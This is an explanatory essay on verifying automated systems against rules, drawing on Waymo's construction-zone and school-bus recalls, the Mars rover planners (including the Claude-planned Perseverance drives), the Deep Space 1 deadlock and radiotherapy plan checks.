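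On 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between cones marking a closed lane and entered lanes under construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day. A passenger who rode that month told CBS News that their car sped up despite construction signs and flashing lights, and that police chased it.

On 8 June Waymo's safety board decided to recall all 3,871 of its vehicles capable of driverless freeway travel. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo told NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, that the cars could enter construction zones and drive there at speed because of "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards and/or failing to recognize" the zone. In the 17 June version, Waymo planned new operating procedures and software that would keep cars out of construction zones and detect when a car was inside one. In the amended 2 July version,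 it listed software that recognises construction zones better, ranks them more appropriately against other hazards, and slows the car when it may be inside one. Waymo also gave its remote staff more ways to help a car that had entered a zone.

Waymo updated the cars between 16 and 29 June. According to the filing, the first return to freeways was on 25 June, while Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* puts the return in July.

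The problem came back in the autumn. On 5 November three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, and on 6 November another tried to pass Highway Patrol vehicles deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* gives these dates. On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state, calling the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". The ban stays until Waymo shows it has corrected the faults.

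Waymo replied that the encounters on Route 101 involved no injuries or collisions, and it suspended freeway rides in its other markets too. It continued its service on surface streets, where it said it provided more than half a million trips a week. On 19 November it filed two more recalls, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. One concerned closed freeway lanes, and Waymo was still working on a remedy. The other followed a collision at an intersection where a car had obeyed an officer's directions before something briefly blocked its view of the officer.

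Potter reports that Waymo also defended its safety record, claiming 95 per cent fewer serious crashes and 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers, and described the freeway events as largely isolated. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* partly supports this, as the newspaper's own analysis of federal data found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling. These figures do not address the DMV's complaint, because a car that drives through a construction zone without hitting anyone adds nothing to the crash statistics, even though the workers there were relying on the cones to keep traffic out. An average over all of Waymo's driving also reveals little about the small share that passes closed freeway lanes.

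This case is weaker evidence about ranking than the word "prioritizing" suggests. Waymo attributed the Phoenix incidents to cars that did not recognise the closures. Ranking cannot help there, because if a car has not recognised a zone, every plan scores zero on the rule against entering it. Waymo mentioned priorities only for the Bay Area incidents, and its "and/or" wording leaves unclear how many of the seven cars recognised the zone and drove in anyway. The June update changed both recognition and priorities, so we cannot tell from the November failures which change fell short. The filing also does not describe how the software sets its priorities, which may be ranked rules, weights in a sum, or something learned from data. Waymo's December 2025 recall over school buses was more explicit about priorities. The remedy described in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) stops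 cars from putting the duty not to impede other vehicles above staying stopped for the bus.

The case shows that Waymo, after years of running a driverless service, considered wrong priorities a likely enough cause to name them in a federal filing and rewrite them. Unlike one driver's misjudgment of a row of cones, such an error can affect many cars at once. Seven Waymo cars entered closed lanes on the same day.

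A rulebook would at least make it easy to tell whether a car drove between the cones because it never detected the construction zone or because it ranked something else above the rule against entering one. The planner computes a score for every rule on every plan it considers, and it could store those scores. For each car, an investigator would look up the chosen plan's score for entering a construction zone, which would be zero if the car had never detected the zone and high if it had.

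## The facts a rule depends on

A checker works on facts that other software or a person supplies. If those facts are false, a plan can satisfy the formula that encodes a rule and still break the rule on the street, as can happen when a construction zone goes undetected.

School-bus law is a good test case because the rule leaves little to interpret. All 50 US states require drivers to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, a sign that swings out from the side of the bus, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls more than 3,000 vehicles over faulty software*. As a formula:

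G(active_bus → ¬pass)

Here *active_bus* is true when a stopped school bus ahead is showing those signals, and *pass* is true when the car drives past it. By late January 2026, school districts in Austin and Atlanta had counted 32 violations of this rule by Waymo robotaxis.

### From camera image to symbol

*Symbol grounding* is the link between a symbol in a formula and the thing it stands for. For *active_bus* in a typical automated car, the link is a chain of programs. One finds objects in the camera images and labels one a school bus. Another checks for lit red lamps and an extended arm, using several images because a flashing lamp is dark part of the time. The result is usually a probability, such as a 93 per cent chance that the signals are active. The software compares the probability with a threshold to get "true" or "false", though the car may ask a person if the two are close. The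 checker receives only the final "true" or "false".

If *active_bus* is false while the bus is loading children, the checker approves a plan to drive past it. The car stops unnecessarily if *active_bus* is true while the signals are off.

The symbol must also cover the same situations as the rule. Texas law applies to a bus that displays visual stop signals. In NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), investigators asked Waymo about a wider set of events, including passing a bus that is just beginning to extend its stop arm. A symbol that becomes true only when the arm is fully extended would miss that case.

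### What the cars got wrong

On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta approached the right side of a stopped school bus, stopped, and then drove around the front of the bus and down its left side. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), which describes the manoeuvre, opened the federal inquiry on 17 October. Waymo said the car approached from an angle where it could not see the flashing lights and stop sign (quoted in ConsumerAffairs, *How do self-driving cars behave around school buses?*). It also said the bus was partly blocking the driveway the car was leaving (Los Angeles Times, *Driverless Waymo taxis under investigation after failing to stop for a school bus*, 2025).

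If that is right, the software treated signals it could not see as off, even though it had other evidence that they were on. The car passed close to children getting off the bus and to the crossing control arm, a bar at the front that makes children walk far enough ahead for the driver to see them. A bus with that arm out is very probably showing its red lights too.

Waymo's engineers traced other incidents to a different false fact. The company's cars are programmed not to impede buses and other priority vehicles. This rule had not caused such incidents before a software release, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. After that, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes wrongly calculated that it was in the bus's way, and drove on to clear the road.

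Waymo updated its cars between 5 and 17 November and filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles on 10 December. NHTSA published the filing, in which Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault. The update prioritizes staying stopped for the bus, so a wrong prediction about what the bus will do should no longer cause a car to start moving. A car that doesn't detect the bus's lights may still drive past.

School Transportation News reports that Austin's school district counted five more violations after a 5 November letter from Waymo. Some of those cars may not have had the update yet, but that cannot explain the later cases. The district knew of 20 incidents by 5 December, and *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports 23 in Austin and nine in Atlanta by late January. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reports another in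 Austin on 25 March.

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a "recall query" to find out whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Most of the reported incidents happened after 17 November 2025, when every car had the update, so the update did not end the problem. It may still have had some effect, because the faulty release was in wide use for only about two months and the period since then has been much longer.

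### The answer from Novi

One of the later incidents has a known immediate cause. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, gives a preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped in the right westbound lane of East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up students. Its red lights were flashing and both its stop arms were out. The weather was clear and it was daylight. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it.

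The Waymo car sent a question to a remote assistant: "is this a school bus with active signals?" Before the assistant answered, a fourth car passed the bus, this time on the Waymo's side of the road. The assistant, who was in Novi, Michigan, then answered "No". The Waymo drove past the bus while the stop arms were still extended, and the car behind it followed, but nobody was hurt.

The car had acted correctly until it got the answer. The NTSB has not explained why the assistant said "No". The question combines two facts, whether the vehicle is a school bus and whether its signals are active, so the answer doesn't show which of them the assistant rejected. The quoted prompt also has no "I can't tell" option, though the assistant's screen may have had one. Under the industry definition that the NTSB cites, a remote assistant gives information or advice and the automated system does the driving.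 In this case the advice set the value of a symbol, and the system drove accordingly.

Five of the six vehicles that passed the bus that morning were ordinary passenger cars, so human drivers broke the rule too. According to Republic World's *US Safety Board Opens Probe Into Waymo Robotaxis Passing Stopped School Buses* (2026), Waymo says its cars handle thousands of encounters with school buses a week and that it is "confident" they do better than human drivers. If "thousands" means only 2,000 a week, the 26 incidents that the two districts knew of by early December amount to fewer than one per thousand encounters over the autumn term. This estimate is rough because it leaves out violations that no camera or witness recorded, and because many of the encounters may have been with buses whose signals were off.

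Waymo also points out that none of these incidents caused a collision and that it has received no citations since March 2026. The lack of collisions is evidence about harm, not compliance, and some incidents came close to a collision. A lawyer for the Austin district described a car that drove past a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. The lack of citations is better evidence of improvement, at least in Austin, where bus cameras record violations and Waymo received about 20 citations the previous autumn. It is weaker evidence elsewhere. Police in California could not ticket a driverless car until a new law took effect in July 2026. Schools everywhere were also closed for part of the period.

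### Other fleets

More is known about Waymo's failures than about any other company's, but that doesn't mean its cars are the worst. In October 2025 NHTSA was investigating Tesla's driver-assistance system over 58 incidents in which cars ran red lights or broke other traffic laws, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tesla’s ‘Full Self-Driving’ Faces Another Federal Safety Probe* (2025). The investigation covered about 2.9 million vehicles, all of which need a driver to supervise them. A year later the agency began investigating claims that Tesla's driverless robotaxis speed in school zones. The evidence so far is thin. AutoSpies' *NHTSA Opens Probe For Tesla Robotaxis Speeding And Ignoring School Zones* lists one report to the agency, three social-media reports and three links to videos.

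School Transportation News' *Autonomous Vehicle Implications* mentions tests staged by the Dawn Project, a group that campaigns against Tesla's software. In these tests, a Tesla did not stop for a bus's signals and hit child-sized dummies. The group could choose conditions in which the car would fail, so the tests show that the failure is possible but not how common it is.

These accounts do not establish whether a false fact caused the violations. A car that speeds through a school zone may have missed the sign, or it may have registered the limit and given priority to something else. The same ambiguity applies to Waymo in the construction zones. The accounts also do not include how often each fleet encountered a red light or a school zone, so they cannot be used to rank the companies.

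### A third verdict

The Atlanta car needed a way to represent that it did not know whether the lights were on. *Three-valued logic* adds "unknown" to "true" and "false". A statement made of several parts is unknown if the unknown parts could change the result, and otherwise it keeps its ordinary value. For the school-bus formula, this gives:

| Plan | Signals active | Signals off | Signals unknown |
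|---|---|---|---|
| Drive past | Violates | Complies | Unknown |
| Wait | Complies | Complies | Complies |

The last column shows that waiting complies with the rule whatever the lights are doing, so the car can choose a plan that is certain to be lawful without determining their state.

The usual method evaluates a formula part by part, which is sometimes too cautious. Suppose a rule requires that either the signals are on and the car is stationary, or the signals are off and the car is moving at less than 20 km/h. A stationary car complies whether the signals are on or off. But if the state of the signals is unknown, the method marks each half of the rule as unknown, and therefore the whole rule as unknown. The checker can avoid this by testing the plan once with the signals on and once with them off. The number of tests doubles with each additional unknown fact, so ten unknown facts require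 1,024 tests.

A car can't learn some facts by waiting. A camera can show the surface of floodwater but not its depth. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, an empty Waymo car came to an impassable flooded stretch of a 40 mph road on 20 April 2026, and the company changed its operations the same day.

A verdict of "unknown" also doesn't settle what the car should do. The cautious policy is to assume the worst and stop, but a stopped car can do harm too. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) describes how a confused Waymo car blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin around the start of March 2026. Remote staff did not solve the problem. A police officer drove the car into a parking garage within a minute and a half of arriving, according to the Texas Tribune (2026).

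### Stopping at a 1 per cent suspicion

How likely must it be that a stopped bus's signals are active before a car should stop? In an example with invented numbers, a fleet meets 10,000 stopped buses, and its software estimates the probability that each bus's signals are active. These probabilities are *calibrated*, meaning that the signals are active in 2 per cent of the cases rated 2 per cent, and so on.

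| Estimated chance that signals are active | Encounters | Signals active | Signals off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 6,000 | 6 | 5,994 |
| 2% | 2,000 | 40 | 1,960 |
| 20% | 500 | 100 | 400 |
| 70% | 500 | 350 | 150 |
| 99% | 1,000 | 990 | 10 |

The car stops whenever the estimate reaches a threshold. Each threshold leads to a different mix of errors:

| Threshold for stopping | Violations | Needless stops |
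|---|---|---|
| 50% | 146 | 160 |
| 10% | 46 | 560 |
| 1% | 6 | 2,520 |
| Always stop | 0 | 8,514 |

Lowering the threshold from 10 to 1 per cent prevents 40 violations and adds 1,960 needless stops, or 49 for each violation prevented. Preventing the last six violations would add another 5,994 needless stops, or 999 for each violation.

Whether that is worthwhile depends on how bad each error is. If a violation costs V and a needless stop costs S, driving past a bus whose signals are active with probability p has an expected cost of pV, and stopping has an expected cost of (1 − p)S. Stopping is cheaper when

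p > S / (S + V)

A threshold of 1 per cent is therefore right if a violation is 99 times as bad as a needless stop. For a bus with children around it, that ratio seems low if anything, since most needless stops delay the car by a few seconds. The law requires drivers to stop for every active bus and contains no such ratio, but with any threshold above zero, the car will sometimes fail to stop.

Many needless stops would be short, because the car can look again and a few more images may show the lamps lit. But a better view can be harder to get. In Atlanta, the car would have had to move in front of the bus to see the lights on its other side.

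The calculation also fails if the probabilities are wrong. Suppose the signals are actually active in 1 per cent of the 6,000 cases that the software rates at 0.1 per cent. The 1 per cent threshold then leads to 60 violations in that group instead of six, and the software's output gives no warning.

### Confidence sets

*Conformal prediction* is a method for getting a dependable error rate out of a detector whose probabilities may be badly calibrated. Instead of one answer, it gives a set of answers that contains the true one at a chosen rate, say 99 per cent. It takes three steps:

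1. Collect past encounters in which people have established whether the signals were active. Score each as 1 minus the probability that the detector gave to the true answer, so a high score means a bad miss.
2. Sort the scores from low to high and pick a cut-off. With n encounters and an accepted error rate α, it is the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. For 999 encounters and α = 0.01, that is the 990th.
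3. For a new bus, keep every answer whose score would not exceed the cut-off.

If the cut-off is 0.97, the set includes every answer the detector rates at least 3 per cent likely. A bus rated 8 per cent likely to be active gets the set {active, off}, which means "unknown", and one rated 2 per cent likely gets {off}. The checker then approves a plan only if the plan complies under every answer in the set.

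The 99 per cent is an average over all encounters, so it can hide the errors that matter. If only one bus in a hundred has its signals on, the sets could omit "active" for every such bus and still be right 99 per cent of the time. Engineers can fix this by calibrating only on buses with active signals, so that the sets include "active" for at least 99 per cent of them. This requires at least 99 recorded encounters with such buses, and many more for a stricter rate.

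New buses must also resemble the recorded ones. In early December 2025, the Austin district lent Waymo a parking lot and seven buses from different manufacturers, and Waymo brought two cars to test there, according to School Transportation News. Such tests supply examples with known answers, but a parking lot may not reproduce a bus half-hidden at a driveway. Confidence sets for whether a car was impeding a bus, if calibrated before the August release, would also have lost their guarantee once Waymo changed its prediction method.

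### Asking someone else

Evidence from another source can settle a doubtful fact if that source fails for different reasons. Suppose cameras miss the signals of one active bus in 100, and laser sensors miss the extended stop arm equally often. If the misses are independent, both sensors fail in one case in 10,000. But if a parked lorry hides both the lamps and the arm, the laser doesn't help. Other drivers' behaviour is poor evidence. On East Oltorf Street, four cars had illegally passed the bus by the time the assistant replied.

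A remote assistant's answer is also evidence with an error rate. Suppose assistants give the wrong answer one time in 20, whether the signals are on or off, and the car's software puts the chance of active signals at 50 per cent when it sends the question. After a "No", the chance is still

(0.5 × 0.05) / (0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.95) = 5 per cent

A car that stops when the chance reaches 1 per cent should therefore stay where it is. If its sensors had put the chance at 90 per cent, the "No" would lower it only to 32 per cent. If a second assistant also says "No", the 5 per cent falls to about 0.3 per cent, and the car can go. This again assumes that the assistants' errors are independent, which is doubtful if both look at the same poor video.

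It makes sense to demand more evidence for "No" than for "Yes", because a mistaken "No" sends the car past the children, while a mistaken "Yes" usually causes a short wait. The software could require a second opinion before accepting a "No", and could prevent any answer from overriding its cameras when they detect flashing lamps. These safeguards would require more staff and make waits longer. NHTSA asked Waymo in December 2025 which criteria its cars and remote assistants use to decide that a car may proceed past a stopped bus.

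A company can also keep its cars away from places where it cannot establish the fact reliably. The Austin district asked Waymo to stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until the company could guarantee compliance, but Waymo refused. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman asks what criteria a company should use to decide when to stop operating if there is proof that its software is breaking road rules, and mentions safety drivers as another option. A driver on board would have seen the bus on East Oltorf Street without depending on a prompt and a video link to Michigan.

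## Checking a whole plan before it runs: Mars rovers and radiotherapy

The remote assistant in Novi had to answer while the car waited in traffic, but a Mars rover team has hours to check a day's commands, and a radiotherapy clinic often has days to check a treatment. That gives people time to go through the entire plan and correct many mistakes in its rules and facts. They still depend on the third condition, that the machine does what the checked plan says.

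### Stepping through a plan

Researchers often describe planning problems in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), a shared format dating from 1998. Each action has *preconditions*, which must be true before it starts, and *effects*, which are the facts it changes. A *plan validator* starts from the initial state and goes through the actions in order, confirming each action's preconditions and then applying its effects. At the end, it checks whether the final state meets the goal. The best-known validator, *VAL* (Howey, Long and Fox, 2004), checked several thousand plans in an international planning competition.

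Suppose a rover is parked at a rock with its arm stowed. It has to drill the rock, photograph it and end the day at a ridge. A planner proposes four actions:

| Step | Preconditions | State before the step | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Unfold arm | Arm stowed | At rock, arm stowed | Arm out |
| 2. Drill | At rock, arm out | At rock, arm out | Rock drilled |
| 3. Photograph | At rock | At rock, arm out | Photo taken |
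| 4. Drive to ridge | At rock, arm stowed | At rock, arm out | Fails |

VAL also suggests repairs. Here it would suggest making "arm stowed" true before step 4, which a planner can do by adding an action that stows the arm. The plan is then valid, but the rover photographs the rock after drilling a hole in it. If the scientists wanted a picture of the untouched surface, the goal alone cannot express that, because the final state is the same whether the rover drills or takes the photograph first.

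PDDL3, a later version of the language, adds constraints on the whole trajectory, such as "always", "at most once" and "sometime before". If a constraint requires the photograph to come sometime before the drilling, the validator rejects the plan until steps 2 and 3 are swapped. In *VAL is 'The Automatic Validation Tool For PDDL, including PDDL3 and PDDL+'*, King's College London lists versions of VAL that handle these constraints.

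Actions that take time can have *invariants*, conditions that must hold from start to finish. Take a solar-powered rover that starts a four-hour drive at sunrise with its battery at 50 per cent. Driving uses 16 percentage points an hour, and the panels supply 8 more points an hour with each hour that passes. After t hours the charge is

c(t) = 50 − 16t + 4t²

The charge is 50 per cent at the start and end of the drive but 34 per cent in the middle. If the battery must stay above 40 per cent, a validator that checks only the start and end approves the drive. VAL finds the times at which the charge crosses the limit, about 0.8 and 3.2 hours, and reports that the plan breaks the invariant between those times.

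A validator follows a single run, so it is much faster than a search through all possible runs. But it assumes that every action has exactly the effects in its description, and its own code can be wrong. Abdulaziz and Lammich (2018) point out that VAL's optimisations for speed make it hard to see whether the program matches the definition of PDDL, which matters if lives depend on the plan.

A plan with branches can run in more than one way, so checking it takes a model checker. *As You Wish*, by Zuzuárregui and Carpin, describes a system for farm robots in which one language model turns a farmer's request into a mission. A second writes a temporal formula for the same request, and the model checker SPIN tests the mission against the formula. The two models first compare only the number of tasks they found, because sharing more made their answers less independent. A model from another company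 then judges whether sample runs that satisfy the formula match the request.

The method can catch a mission that takes a thermal picture instead of the carbon dioxide reading the farmer asked for. But the formulas use a part of temporal logic without "always", so a ban on entering an area has to be written as "stay out until the mission is over". If the farmer doesn't mention the ban, neither model is likely to include it.

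### Flight rules

A spacecraft's *flight rules* are the limits engineers set on its commands. A flight rule might forbid driving with the arm out or pointing a camera at the Sun. On most missions, a ground team writes a timed sequence of commands designed to satisfy every known limit. Software then simulates the sequence and flags possible violations. One such program for the Mars Reconnaissance Orbiter performs more than 50 checks, according to Tech Briefs. Some checks determine whether a rule is broken, while others only gather the data a person needs to judge.

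Earlier Mars rovers all worked from a master sequence of commands (Parjan, 2024). Perseverance stopped doing so on 5 October 2023. Since then, software called On Board Planner has adjusted the rover's schedule to conditions on Mars and to how long activities really take (Chien, Francis and Gaines, *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars*, 2026). The change raised the rover's scientific output by more than 10 per cent (Aerospace America, *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet*, 2026).

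The planner also changes what the ground team approves. With a fixed sequence, reviewers could see when each activity would start, but now the rover can move an activity to a time nobody reviewed. Two activities might each be safe alone but drain the battery if they overlap, so the team has to rely on the limits it gives the planner and on the planner staying within them.

### Two drives planned by Claude

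On 8 and 10 December 2025, the Perseverance rover drove 210 and 246 metres along the rim of Jezero Crater on routes planned by Claude, Anthropic's AI model. These were the first AI-planned drives on another world, according to *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) by the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which operates the rover for NASA.

Human drivers normally sketch a route as waypoints no more than 100 metres apart. For these drives, JPL gave Claude high-resolution images from orbit, ground-slope data, and material from JPL's years of experience with rovers. Claude identified features such as bedrock, boulder fields and sand ripples. According to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*, it also joined ten-metre segments into a path, criticised and revised its own waypoints, and wrote the commands in Rover Markup Language,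 a format made for Mars rovers.

JPL then ran the commands through a "digital twin", a software replica of the rover, to make sure they were fully compatible with the rover's flight software. The engineers verified more than 500,000 telemetry variables, the readings that a rover reports about itself. Anthropic says the simulation also projected the rover's positions and predicted hazards. The 500,000 figure measures how much of the simulated rover the engineers checked, not how many kinds of ground they tried.

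The engineers made only minor changes. One stretch of the route ran through a narrow corridor between sand ripples, which showed more clearly in ground-level pictures than in orbital ones. The drivers divided that stretch more finely. Anthropic says Claude had not seen the ground-level pictures, whereas JPL says the AI used the same imagery and data as human planners. Anthropic's version explains the correction better, and it attributes the change to the pictures rather than the simulation.

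The rover also made driving decisions itself, using a program called AutoNav that steers it around obstacles between waypoints. JPL's animation of the second drive shows the rover comparing different paths. In its standard mode, AutoNav avoids hazards that the cameras detect and "keepout zones" that human planners mark in advance. *Roving on the Edge* (Maimone, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports that Perseverance had covered about three-quarters of its total distance in this mode by 11 December 2025.

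The rover's safe arrival is therefore weak evidence that Claude's route was safe by itself, since AutoNav might have corrected a worse one. A map of the second drive is somewhat better evidence. NASA describes the rover's actual track as very close to the planned one, so AutoNav probably made no large detours. But there were only two drives, and experts had corrected the plans first.

Human planners also misjudge the ground. In autumn 2024, the team chose a route up the crater rim with a slope of 15 to 20 degrees, which they considered simple because it looked like ground that rovers had crossed before. The soil was much looser, and many drives stopped early because the wheels slipped too much. On another sandy slope, slip exceeded 94 per cent, so 100 metres of wheel travel would have moved the rover less than 6 metres. A digital twin that modelled the soil as too firm would show the rover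 reaching the top.

The rover measures slip by tracking features in its pictures of the ground. Later in the climb, it reached a 75-metre stretch with so few visible features that the tracking kept failing, which ended two drives. For the third, the planners switched off the usual response to failed measurements and required only one success every 20 metres. They did this because the ground was firm and the rover is designed to free itself even after 20 metres of wheel motion without progress. An automatic checker with only the usual limit would have rejected this sensible plan.

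Machines on Earth that stand in for the rover can also stop matching it. When Perseverance received new driving software in August 2025, its full-scale test rover had been short of wheel motors for months because engineers had taken some for endurance tests. Maimone and colleagues explain that the team sent the software anyway but kept the new features switched off until it had finished testing them.

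### The deadlock on Deep Space 1

A NASA experiment in 1999 shows how a machine can fail to carry out a good plan. In the experiment, an AI system called Remote Agent controlled the spacecraft Deep Space 1 for a few days. One part of the system made plans, a second part called the executive carried them out, and a third diagnosed faults.

Two years before the flight, a NASA team used SPIN to check some of the executive's core code. Havelund, Lowry and colleagues report in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight* that modelling about 3,000 lines of code took 12 person-weeks, while each search took at most 20 seconds. The team found five errors, four of which arose when tasks running at the same time interrupted each other at a bad moment. The programmers said that testing would probably have missed them.

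Engineers also tested the Remote Agent on a series of simulators and spare flight computers. *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* (Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, 1999) reports that specialists reviewed records of the normal scenarios and a program checked them against the flight rules.

The Remote Agent took control on 17 May 1999. Its planner immediately behaved differently than it had in ground tests. A file of asteroid targets on the spacecraft did not match the one on Earth, so the planner was solving a slightly different problem, though it still found a correct plan. Early the next morning, the team noticed that the Remote Agent had not switched off the ion engine when it should have. The plan included the command, but the executive had stopped carrying out the plan.

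Two tasks in the executive were waiting for each other. The sequence was roughly this:

1. Task A checks for new signals from task B and finds none, so it decides to sleep.
2. Before A falls asleep, B sends a signal.
3. A goes to sleep and misses the signal.
4. B waits for A's reply, which A would send only after waking.

This is a *deadlock*. It occurs only if a signal arrives in the tiny interval between A's check and its sleep, and it had never happened in more than 300 hours of system tests. A plan validator could not have found it either, because the fault was outside the plan.

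The 1997 check had found the same pattern of error in another part of the executive, but programmers wrote the faulty code after that check had ended. The check was meant to try out the method, and nobody had the resources to extend it to the whole system. After the failure, Havelund's team received the code without being told where the fault was. Over a weekend, some members picked out about 700 suspicious lines, others built a model from them, and the checker found the deadlock in that model. The team had an advantage, though, because several members recognised the pattern from 1997.

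The mission's managers had a fix within a day but declined to send it, because they thought it hadn't been tested enough and the deadlock was unlikely to recur. They ran a new six-hour scenario on the old code instead, and the Remote Agent met the rest of its objectives. This was reasonable for a short experiment that ground controllers could end with one command. A car fleet that drives millions of miles would have to expect the rare timing that caused the deadlock to recur.

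### A treatment plan and its limits

A radiotherapy plan is a set of machine settings, including the beam's angles, its changing shape and the amount of radiation from each direction. Staff outline the tumour and nearby organs on a CT scan, often with the help of software. A doctor prescribes a dose in grays (Gy), a unit of absorbed energy per kilogram of tissue, and sets dose limits for the organs. An optimisation program then searches for settings that meet the prescription and the limits. In one AI method, a model trained on earlier patients' plans predicts a good distribution of dose, and the program searches for settings that come close to it.

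Many of the limits combine dose and volume. For prostate cancer, a common one is that no more than 20 per cent of the rectum should receive 70 Gy or more. If the outlined rectum is 60 cm³ and 9 cm³ of it receives that dose, the share is 15 per cent and the plan complies. But if the outline left out 5 cm³ of rectum next to the tumour, all of it above 70 Gy, the true share is 14 out of 65 cm³, or about 22 per cent, and the plan breaks the limit.

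Clinics use several checks before treatment. In an *independent dose calculation*, a second program calculates the dose from the machine settings using its own model of the beam. A large difference between the two results suggests that one is wrong. However, if both programs use the same wrong outline, their results will agree despite the error.

For complex plans, staff may also deliver the treatment to a block of detectors in place of the patient. They compare each measured dose with the plan, and usually allow for small errors in both dose and position. With tolerances of 3 per cent and 2 millimetres, the score for a point is the smallest value of

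γ = √((dose difference / 3%)² + (distance / 2 mm)²)

that the plan gives at any nearby position. The point passes if γ is at most 1. If the measured dose is 4 per cent too low at its own position, γ there is 1.33. But if the planned dose one millimetre away differs from the measurement by only 1 per cent, γ is 0.60 and the point passes. A clinic might accept a plan when 95 per cent of the points pass. The other 5 per cent could be scattered harmlessly or could lie together beside the spinal cord, and the percentage doesn't distinguish between them.

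Finally, a medical physicist reviews the plan and a doctor approves it. Both check for problems that do not show up in the numbers, such as a prescription that does not suit the patient or a plan for the wrong side of the body.

### What the clinical checks catch

In *Quality Control Quantification* (2012), Ford, Terezakis and colleagues studied 292 potentially serious incidents from two American clinics and judged which of 15 common checks could have detected each one. The physicist's review could have detected 63 per cent, and no other single check could have detected half. Seven checks together could have detected 97 per cent. Measuring individual plans before treatment added almost nothing, because most of the incidents involved errors that such measurements would not detect, such as wrong information that the machine would have followed exactly.

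Reviewers catch fewer errors than they could. *The Effectiveness of Pretreatment Physics Plan Review* (Gopan, Zeng and colleagues, 2016) examined 125 serious near misses that physicists reviewed and could have detected. The physicists found 47 of them, or 38 per cent. This figure is only a rough guide because it comes from reports that staff chose to file. It leaves out errors that nobody noticed and errors that a physicist corrected without filing a report.

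Measurement is also poor at detecting the faulty deliveries it is meant to catch. *Institutional Patient-Specific IMRT QA Does Not Predict Unacceptable Plan Delivery* (Kry, Molineu and colleagues, 2014) compared clinics' own measurements with an outside test in which each clinic irradiated a plastic head containing detectors. Across 855 irradiations, the clinics' measurements flagged only 2 to 18 per cent of the deliveries that failed the outside test, depending on how the researchers read the results. In a 2019 study of 339 such tests, Kry and colleagues found that an independent calculation was 12 times as sensitive to failures as the clinics' measurements, though neither method was good at finding modest errors.

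The calculation in the 2019 study did better than the clinics' measurements on real machines. It used a beam model built from reference data for many machines, so it could expose a clinic whose own beam model was inaccurate. The clinics' measurements had also used loose tolerances and simpler shapes than a head. A measurement is still the more direct way to find out that a particular machine does not move its parts as commanded.

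These checks before treatment cannot establish where the organs will be on the day of a session. Over a course that may last weeks, a tumour can shrink, the patient can lose weight, and the bladder's fullness can vary from day to day. Staff therefore often take new images before a session and reposition the patient or adapt the plan. The rover team had the same difficulty with the soil on the crater rim. In both settings, a simulation can show what the commands will do if the model of the ground or the body is right, but people need new observations to check the model.

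### Reviewing plans that are nearly always good

AI can produce treatment plans that doctors want to use. In *Clinical Integration of Machine Learning for Curative-Intent Radiation Treatment of Patients with Prostate Cancer*, McIntosh, Conroy and colleagues (2021) had doctors compare AI-generated plans with human-made ones without knowing which was which. The doctors judged 89 per cent of the AI plans acceptable and preferred the AI plan in 72 per cent of comparisons. The median time for the whole planning process fell from 118 to 47 hours.

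The doctors picked the AI plan in 83 per cent of cases for past patients, but in only 61 per cent when their choice determined the treatment of a patient they were about to treat. This suggests that reviewers don't approve AI plans without scrutiny. But these doctors had a human plan to compare with the AI one, and a clinic that adopts AI planning to save time usually won't make both.

Rare errors are also harder to spot. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images. People missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only one image in a hundred did. The numbers will differ for professionals reviewing plans, but a physicist who has approved hundreds of good plans in a row is also looking for something rare.

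This does not mean that a better planner makes the whole process worse. With invented numbers:

| Bad plans from the planner | Share the reviewer catches | Bad plans that run, per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | 200 |
| 0.5% | 60% | 20 |
| 0.5% | 30% | 35 |
| 0.5% | 0% | 50 |

Even if the reviewer catches nothing, fewer bad plans remain than in the first row, because the planner makes so few. But a clinic that wrongly assumed the reviewer still catches 60 per cent would expect 20 bad plans to remain when the actual number would be 35. It would have no easy way to notice, because a reviewer may find few errors either because there are few or because the reviewer misses many.

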